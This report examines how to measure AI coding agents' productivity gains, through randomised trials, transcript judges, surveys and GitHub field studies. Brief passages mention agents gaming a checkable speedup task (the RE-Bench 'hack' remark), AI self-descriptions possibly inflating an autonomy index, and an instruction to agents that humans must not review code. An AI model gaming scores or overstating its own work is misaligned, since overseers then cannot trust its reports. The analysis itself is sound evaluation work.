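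Unfinished tasks can create a similar bias after tasks are randomly assigned. If developers give up on tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the quicker ones remain, and work without AI looks faster than it is. One developer in the late trial completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Agents also made time harder to measure. An engineer might start an agent on a payment bug, work on the search page for two hours while it runs, and then spend an hour checking the fix. If she reports three hours for the payment bug, she counts two of them twice, which makes AI look slow. If she reports one hour, she leaves out any time she lost to interruptions while working on the search page. Some of METR's participants found such times difficult to report, and the error could go in either direction.

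METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI sped up these developers. It also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR treats the data as very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown since early 2025.

### Differences between tasks and developers

If AI helps some tasks far more than others, withholding the tasks it helps most can greatly distort the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in the data that METR released. The time saving was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It was 25% for the developer whom AI seemed to help most.

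This gives limited support to METR's explanation, since it suggests that developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with. But TFD gives no measure of uncertainty, and its one-hour cut-off was chosen after some experimenting because it produced a larger difference. The 25% is also the highest of many individual estimates, so some of it may be luck.

TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the sample. This raised the estimated saving to 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess.

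Methods of this kind cannot account for tasks unlike any in the data. In the gym example, none of the 70 hours of submitted work shows a saving, so the same adjustment would still give an estimate of zero, although the true saving is 24%.

### Other ways to run the trial

Researchers can stop developers from withholding tasks by choosing the tasks themselves, as earlier trials often did. In one trial, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that the task was basic, that developers could see the tests, and that the models had probably trained on similar code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the earlier productivity studies it reviews all tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents.

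A fixed task can use a large real codebase instead, but most participants won't know the code. The early-2025 trial suggests that familiarity reduces the benefit of AI, so testing people who are new to the code may overstate how much AI helps a project's own maintainers. The gym company could partly avoid this by giving the same sealed feature request to several of its own engineers.

Another option is to keep developers' own tasks but make the trial short and intensive, perhaps with higher pay. An engineer who won't give up AI for three months may agree to three days. METR expects participants to comply better in such trials. It would also be easier to supervise how they record their time. But a three-day trial is too short to show whether code written quickly is slow to change a month later.

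METR also considers randomising people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody in the AI group then has a reason to withhold the tasks that AI does best. But fewer people may agree to take part, because half of them will have to work without AI. Differences between people also no longer cancel out. Suppose programmers' speeds vary with a standard deviation of 30%. With eight people in each group, one group will be at least 15% faster than the other by luck about a third of the time.

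None of these designs accounts for task substitution, where people do different tasks because AI has made some of them quick. Some of METR's participants said they had done this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes colleagues using AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Suppose that program would take 25 hours to write by hand and takes one hour with an agent. A trial that includes it would record 24 hours saved, but somebody's choice to spend an hour on it suggests only that they thought it was worth an hour of other work.

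A trial could measure value instead of time. The gym company might randomly choose which weeks its engineers work with AI, then ask the head of engineering to judge each week's results without knowing whether the team used it. This would credit better documentation and useful extra features, which a comparison of times leaves out, and give little credit for useless features. But one week's work is hard to compare with another's, and people may disagree about what is valuable. Surveys can separate value from speed more easily, as METR's survey of AI use (2026) did, or ask what people would give up to keep their tools, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did. But surveys still depend on the kind of impressions that proved unreliable in the early trial.

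### Trials with 2026 tools

No published trial seems to compare people using 2026 agents with people working without AI. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that developers' preference for using AI had ruled out such a trial.

The nearest substitute is a pilot from November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). (Uplift is how much AI access changes what people produce.) METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same model-training script, with eight hours of active working time each. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

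METR didn't have to ask anyone to work without AI because everybody had a capable model, and nobody could withhold a task because everybody had the same one. However, the result only compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand.

The task also gave participants a number they could check as they worked, and agents are best at this kind of work. The task resembles the RE-Bench task that proved easiest to hack, so the result depends on how well METR could detect false speedups. The pilot, which METR calls a research note, got less review than METR's full studies.

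The gym company may be in a better position than METR to compare using agents with working by hand. It can take every task in its backlog, flip a coin to decide whether each is done with agents or by hand, and tell its employees to do them all. Judging by the width of the confidence interval in METR's first trial, the company would need about 160 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 24%, and about 1,100 for a saving of 10%.

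At two hours each, the 80 tasks done by hand would take 160 hours. If AI saves 24% of that time, the trial would take about 38 more hours of work than using AI for every task. The company's engineers might still complain or secretly use AI, so the company should check a few screen recordings.

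## Estimating time saved from transcripts and surveys

The gym company's trial would need engineers to do 80 tasks by hand, and people who are used to agents may refuse, as METR (2026) found. But the company already has transcripts of its engineers' sessions with agents. An evaluator can add up the time people spent in those sessions and estimate how long the same work would have taken them by hand. Together these give the time savings factor:

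time savings factor = estimated time without AI / human time spent with AI

The weekend's 400 pull requests would have taken an estimated 800 hours to write by hand and needed 133 hours of review, which gives a time-savings factor of 6. The company can time the review, but the 800 hours are a guess because nobody wrote the pull requests by hand.

### Seven people's transcripts

In February 2026, METR tried this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. It measured human time by dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, no matter how many agents the person was directing.

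Suppose a gym engineer types to her agents in nine ten-minute windows on Tuesday. That counts as 90 minutes, so if the work would have taken six hours by hand, her time savings factor is 4. If she also spent 40 minutes reading the agent's code without typing, she actually spent 130 minutes, and the factor is 2.8. Counting windows can also overstate her time, because a one-line message counts as ten minutes.

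To estimate the time without AI, METR first had GPT-4o summarise what the agent did in each transcript while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. METR told GPT-5 to leave out work that the user rejected or abandoned, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that a good engineer wouldn't have introduced. Without the last rule, an agent that broke and fixed the same function four times could get credit for four fixes.

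The estimates for the seven people ran from 2.1x to 11.6x. METR gives the range as about 1.5x to 13x after allowing for day-to-day variation, but that range doesn't allow for errors by the judge.

The person with the highest time-savings factor used Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day and kept at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while his colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR suspects that running agents in parallel raised his factor, but it can't establish this from seven people. Taken literally, his factor of 11.6 means that he did work each day that would have taken about 131 hours without assistance, or 1.7 working years over his 26 active days in January. The person with the lowest factor used Claude Code for 1.3 hours a day and saved about 1.4 hours.

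### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83.

That correlation is high, but it doesn't rule out a consistent error. A judge that tripled every human estimate would still have a correlation of 1. In most of the 34 cases, the judge gave a longer time than the person. The human figures were guesses too, since nobody redid the work by hand.

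METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All their answers were below the study's estimates. Developers in METR's first trial had thought they were working faster than they were, so estimates that exceed even people's own impressions are probably too high. But METR's staff know about that trial and may have given lower answers because of it.

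Two problems would remain even if the judge were accurate. Staff members mostly do what they specialise in, so without AI they would have worked faster than the generic engineer whose time GPT-5 had to estimate. They also spend part of the day on work the transcripts don't cover. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, that day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5.

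Some of the work would not have been done without AI. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would have been skipped. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If such work had no value, a time-savings factor of 4 would shrink to 2.1.

For these reasons, METR calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive a person became. The bound is soft because someone might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, for example by using a chatbot for writing. METR thinks this is unlikely for the seven people it studied.

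### The same method on other records

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had already used the method on 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot, covering many occupations. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%, or a factor of 5.

METR could count human time from the record, but Anthropic had Claude guess from each conversation how long the person had spent reading, thinking and checking. Claude couldn't see any work done afterwards. It estimated that people had done 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes, a speedup of about 25 times. If a teacher then spent two hours correcting the plan, her speedup would be only about 2 times.

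Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates against recorded working times for 1,000 software tasks. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a log-scale correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for developers' own estimates. It overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Using real times makes this check better than METR's in one respect, but it didn't test how well Claude estimates the time people spend *with* AI, which is half of the calculation.

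Epoch AI looked at finished code instead of conversations, studying 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken to write by hand, and Epoch AI took the median estimate and totalled the hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days had code estimated to take at least 24 hours by hand, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% represents only two of 101 contributor-days, so the last quarter of 2025 is a better baseline. The share then was 1.0% of 578 contributor-days, which makes the rise steeper.

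Epoch AI didn't know how long the contributors had worked, so its figures aren't time savings factors. The number of days above 24 hours depends heavily on the judge. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. But the three models agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, and Epoch AI used the same three for every quarter, so the rise is more reliable than the level. Part of the rise could still come from agents writing longer code for the same result. Epoch AI describes its estimates as an upper bound on time saved. It also warns that METR's check of its own judge doesn't carry over, because Epoch AI's judges read code changes instead of transcripts.

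### Three kinds of uplift

Even perfect estimates of time wouldn't show how much more a person had achieved, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheap. This task substitution separates three quantities that people often call uplift. METR defines them as follows:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI takes without it than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose to do now that AI is available.
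- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become, after they have rearranged their time.

METR argues that, under some assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Its example is an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still divides her day evenly between the two, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

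Her old work took eight hours and would take six with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. Her new work takes eight hours and would take twelve without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5.

The increase in value must lie between them because she had a choice both times. With AI, she could have kept her old mix of work and done 1.33 times as much of it in eight hours. She chose a different mix, so the new mix must be worth at least 1.33 times the old one. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of the new mix in a day. She chose the old mix instead, so the new one is worth at most 1.5 times the old. To get an exact figure, METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41-fold.

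The argument assumes that the engineer knows how long each task takes and picks the most valuable mix. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the result in *Formal Uplift* by also assuming that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. These assumptions can fail. A gym company with one new booking system gains little from a second. People also misjudge how AI affects their speed, as the early-2025 trial showed. If the engineer thinks AI helps most with pull requests when it actually helps most with documents, she may move her time to the wrong task, and uplift on new tasks can fall below uplift on old ones. METR accepts that such errors could reverse the order in practice.

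The gap between the limits grows quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same engineer's uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. Transcript studies come closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, and they leave out the tasks that people still do without AI, which pushes the result higher. METR thinks the tasks in its two randomised trials probably fell between old and new, because developers chose them knowing they would have to do some without AI.

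### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if somebody does it only because AI has made it quick. The draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac, a luxury car, cost the same as a Toyota. A driver who switches to the Cadillac is better off, but by less than its old price, because she was never willing to pay that much.

Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them, who started building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had made this easier, but not enough for him to bother. Suppose an app would have taken him two months by hand and now takes 20 minutes. The app is worth less to him than two months of his time, since he didn't build it before, but at least 20 minutes, since he builds it now. The time savings factor counts it as worth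 the full two months, so it can overstate the gain in value without limit.

Many of the gym agent's 400 changes are Cadillac tasks. For example, nobody had planned to spend two hours renaming the variables in a file that worked. Without the agent, people would not have spent most of the 800 hours used to calculate the factor of 6.

Averages over broad categories can hide the same problem. Anthropic combined its estimates of time saved with data on how US workers divide their time between tasks, and calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. METR objects that each category contains many different tasks. Claude may make it five times faster to write a memo from pasted material, but the same category includes memos that require phone calls and a search through old files. People may write more of the easy kind. METR adds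 that *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, later gave upper and lower bounds but still assumed the same speedup for every task in a category.

### When half the work becomes four times faster

How much total output rises when some tasks get faster depends on whether other work can replace those tasks. Suppose a gym engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 planning with the staff who will use it. An agent then makes the coding four times faster. One unit of either task is the amount the engineer did in an hour before the speedup.

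| How the two kinds of work combine | Output before | Output with the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature needs one unit of each | 20 features | 32 features, at 1.25 hours each | 1.6x |
| The units simply add up, and she keeps her hours as they were | 40 units | 20 of planning and 80 of coding | 2.5x |
| Coding can fully replace planning, and she moves all her hours to it | 40 units | 160 units of coding | 4x |

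The first row applies Amdahl's law, using the share of her time she spent coding before AI instead of a function's share of the running time. Cunningham shows that if she divides her time sensibly, her gain in output is at least this figure (here 1.6) and at most the speedup itself (here 4).

The middle row probably overstates what she has gained, because it adds units of coding and planning as if they were worth the same. If they were, she would give up planning and get the fourfold gain. She probably keeps her planning hours because the code is no use without them.

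The estimate also depends on whether coding's half share of her week was measured before or after she started using the agent. If coding takes up half of her week now that she has the agent, it must have taken up more before. For example, a feature that now takes one hour of planning and one hour of coding might have taken one hour of planning and four hours of coding without the agent. Each feature then takes two hours instead of five, so her output rises 2.5-fold even though every feature needs both kinds of work. An evaluator who applied Amdahl's law to today's share would report only a 1.6-fold rise.

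### Asking people about value

Value is hard to judge from a transcript, so METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked them how much AI had sped up their tasks, then asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

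The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. Speed was higher, as the argument about new tasks predicts, but METR had expected a larger gap. Someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand gets a speed figure of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if AI speeds up none of their other work.

METR found a meaningful discrepancy between people's answers to two questions that should agree. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that she would have produced half as much value last month without it. It isn't clear which question people answered better.

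METR examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims as stated, although its reviewers were relying on their own impressions of what agents can do.

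The typical answers are also uncertain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions can be. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 1.3 times as fast, but it had slowed them down.

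Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain because a model estimated the salaries and most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

Surveys disagree about the direction of change. ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports that in polls by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 25% in one year. Atlassian asked different people a different question the second time, so the surveys could both be accurate for their own respondents, but neither gives a company a number it can safely apply to its own engineers.

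Anthropic employees' impressions of their productivity can be compared with a measure of the company's progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff informally estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

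These numbers measure different things. Anthropic's staff compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared the company with its own recent past, when staff already used AI. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, which faster programming doesn't provide. Still, the gap between the numbers is a strong reason not to interpret "12 times as productive" as 12 times the progress. Outsiders can't fully check METR's figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

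### Telling 1x from 10x

METR thinks its transcript method can distinguish a time savings factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100, even if the judge is off by a factor of two or three. That may be enough for the gym company to reject an exaggerated claim. If a vendor promises that engineers will get ten times as much done, but the engineers' transcripts give a factor of 3 before any allowance for Cadillac tasks, the promise is almost certainly false for this team. The company can't tell from the transcripts whether the true gain is 1.2x or 2x, and that difference could decide whether the tools are worth their price.

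The method can also track one team over time, provided the judge stays the same. When the company switches to a newer judge, it should regrade a sample of the old transcripts, or it may mistake the new judge's more generous estimates for engineers working faster. A rising factor could still mean that people are taking on more Cadillac tasks, which they would have skipped if they had to do them by hand. The engineer can check this by picking 30 random tasks each quarter and asking the people who did them, while they still remember, whether they would have done the work by hand. She should then report the factor with and without the tasks they would have skipped.

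METR suggests testing the transcript method against a randomised trial. The gym company's trial would make this easy because the 80 tasks done by hand would have recorded times. Suppose those tasks took 160 hours and the judge, seeing only the finished code, estimates 240. The judge's estimates are then 1.5 times too high for this team's work, so a measured time-savings factor of 4.5 should be reduced to 3. This correction is safest for tasks like those in the trial, and is of little use for a two-month app that nobody would have built by hand.

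## Comparing code produced with software delivered

Even if agents made the gym company's engineers three times faster, its members would not benefit until the company released something they could use. Code goes through several stages before it reaches members' phones, and the output of each stage is counted separately.

| Count | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines added or changed | Whether anybody needed them; agents often write more lines for the same result |
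| Commits | Bundles of changes saved in the project's history | Size, since one engineer saves every hour and another once a day |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for review | Whether anyone accepts them, and whether one job became three requests |
| Merges | Changes accepted into the project | How carefully anyone read them, and whether customers have them yet |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | How much each version contains |
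| Use | Downloads, ratings or bookings | Why people came or stayed away |

Suppose the company merges 150 of the agent's 400 pull requests and ships them all in its usual Monday release. Merges have risen sharply, the number of releases hasn't changed, and members may book no more classes than before. All three counts are accurate, but none isolates AI's effect. Field studies estimate that effect by comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't, and the choice of comparison group can affect the result as much as the choice of count.

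### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked most of this chain for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, sync agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and async agents work on a task unattended and then submit a pull request.

The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active exactly one year earlier. They didn't compare adopters with people who hadn't adopted AI in the same months, because some of those people were probably using it privately. They also required the earlier developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date, since people tend to try a new tool at the start of a busy period. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

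| Count | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

Press reports of these results seem to conflict. IT Brew gives rises of 741% in code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases for sync agents alone. The paper's abstract gives rises of 180% in coding activity, meaning commits, and 30% in releases for all three tools. LeadDev mistakenly credits the 741% to autonomous agents. Quartz (2026) describes rises of 40% and 140% as increases in code submitted for review, but they are rises in commits. Autocomplete raised pull requests by only 11%.

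The last column is the sum of three separate estimates. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so nobody observed a group of developers going from no AI to all three tools and making 180% more commits.

The percentages also give each developer equal weight, however many commits they make. If one gym engineer goes from two commits a week to four and another from 50 to 55, the average rise is 55%, but the team's commits rise by only 13%. This matters here because sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

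Developers who adopted AI tools might have been about to get busier anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software. The rise for sync agents was 109%, so a busy spell probably doesn't explain most of it. The estimate for releases is weaker because it covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and because it ranges from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex.

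Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort such as review. If that output grows by a factor *A* and the effort stays the same, their best-fitting version gives

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. This match is limited evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose both of its parameters to fit the autocomplete results. Under the formula, the number of files would grow only 1.59-fold even if *A* grew without limit. Sync agents exceeded that limit, with 2.87 times as many files, which suggests that they help with later stages too. The researchers call the model highly stylised.

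The number of releases can also stay flat while each release gets better. To measure something closer to what customers receive, Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months hardly changed. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

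They conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching people. The flat total supports this, but the falling share is weaker evidence. If 50,000 apps a month became 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with some audience would still have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. Counts of new apps also leave out improvements to existing ones, such as the gym's.

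### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

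Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so comparing the two groups' output would have overstated the tools' effect. The study instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. These colleagues included 113 people who never adopted AI but faced the same target. The method works if adopters' output would have followed the same trend as those colleagues' had they not adopted AI.

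By this comparison, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The average developer would have opened about 30 that month without AI, not 21, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates AI's effect.

Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. The study's baseline method gives an average gain of 42% after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

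The rise in output probably does not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, because output barely changed when the company announced the target and rose when each developer started using AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, though this is weaker evidence of more work because agents tend to write longer code. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

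Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a company with an old booking service shouldn't expect the average result.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because there were also 3.1 times as many pull requests, about five times as many went unmerged. Pull requests that undid an earlier change became a slightly smaller share of the total, but their number per developer rose 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures wouldn't detect outages or code that has become harder to maintain.

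### Review as the bottleneck

Review at the same company changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 11 pull requests that had no human review before, there were about 99 afterwards.

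The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by two-thirds, even though their share of the total fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 after, so the number with a comment went from 39 to 65. The company handled the remaining increase by letting many more through on automated review or an approval without comment.

A company that requires human review gets a queue of pull requests instead. Suppose the gym's engineers can review 60 pull requests a week and agents submit 80. After ten weeks, 200 are in the queue, and a new one waits more than three weeks for review. Faster agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of merges.

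Other datasets show a similar pattern, though less reliably. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time rose by 91%. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports figures from CircleCI, which runs automatic build and test programs for other firms. Total runs rose by 59%, while runs on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. These two figures may not describe the same teams, because a few very active teams can raise the total without changing the median.

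Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, another analytics firm. Jellyfish says their preliminary paper finds faster coding and no apparent harm to code quality, but no matching improvement in business results. Companies that adopt AI early may also be hiring or launching products, which would increase the amount of code regardless of AI. Firms that already pay to monitor their engineers may not be typical. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* also examines whether AI changes which tasks engineers do. If it does, the same amount of code would represent different work.

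The optimistic reading is that delivery is delayed rather than blocked. Investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only after firms had reorganised around them, as He and colleagues point out. In their own data, the gain was 1.51-fold three months after adoption and 1.99-fold after nine, so a short study would have missed much of it. Demirer and colleagues saw the effect on releases build gradually and expect the gap to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages.

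The two studies differ on why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect on early Claude Code users jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, but it couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of new models. In their test, a month with no model release appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. A company that waits to adopt these tools can catch up quickly if better models caused the gains, but will take longer if practice did.

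People also disagree about how code review should adapt to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as limiting AI's gains and another that wants people accountable at every step. It quotes an instruction to agents at the company StrongDM that says "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

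So review is already adapting, in that changes keep getting merged, but it is much less clear whether it still catches what human review used to catch. The gym company could find out by having a person check a random 5% of automatically approved changes before release and count the serious faults.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies often describe their progress by the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. An Anthropic paper put the company's figure for May 2026 at over 80% of merged code. The Next Web covered the paper under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

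Neither number shows how much more a company produces. If the gym's engineers used to write 1,000 lines a week and an agent now writes 800 of them, AI's share is 80% and output is the same. If the engineers still write 1,000 lines and the agent adds 4,000, AI's share is again 80%, but the company produces five times as many lines.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues measured both quantities using public code in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026). They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of the functions in US developers' commits and that this raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%. Most of the AI's code had apparently replaced code that people would have written. Outsiders can repeat this kind of study on public code, but only somebody with access to Google's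 or Anthropic's private code could check those companies' figures.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure work instead of lines of code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It placed more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

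The index is built from Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Small errors at the boundary between levels could change the result substantially. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and the rater mistakenly rates a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4, a reported 26% means a true figure of about 19%. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, unless the rater now gives higher ratings for the same work or agents have become better at describing their own work.

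AI's share of tasks can also rise without AI taking over work from people. If staff still lead 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the total.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other laboratories could produce the same index and third parties could validate it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings. They would also need to check that the records cover work that leaves little trace on Slack.

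Anthropic also asks whether AI has doubled the overall pace of its progress, and it has reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Overall progress is closer to software delivered than to code produced, so Claude's 52-fold speedup of training code doesn't show whether that pace has doubled.

The word "sustained" matters because progress is hard to measure over short periods. Suppose a capability score normally rises 12 points a year and any estimate of the rise can be off by 3. After three months, doubling the pace would add 6 points instead of 3, a difference which is no larger than the possible error. After a year, the difference would be 12 points.

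METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an external review of Anthropic's reasoning that covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, objects that staff surveys of this kind are poorly calibrated and that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the pace is above or below double.

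Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that AI caused it, since Anthropic may have added staff and computing power over the same months. He and his colleagues could compare adopters with coworkers who weren't using AI, but there is no equivalent company working without Claude to compare Anthropic with. An evaluator inside the company could at least record how staff numbers and computing power changed, and estimate how much those changes alone would have sped up progress.

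## Deciding how far to rely on an agent's result

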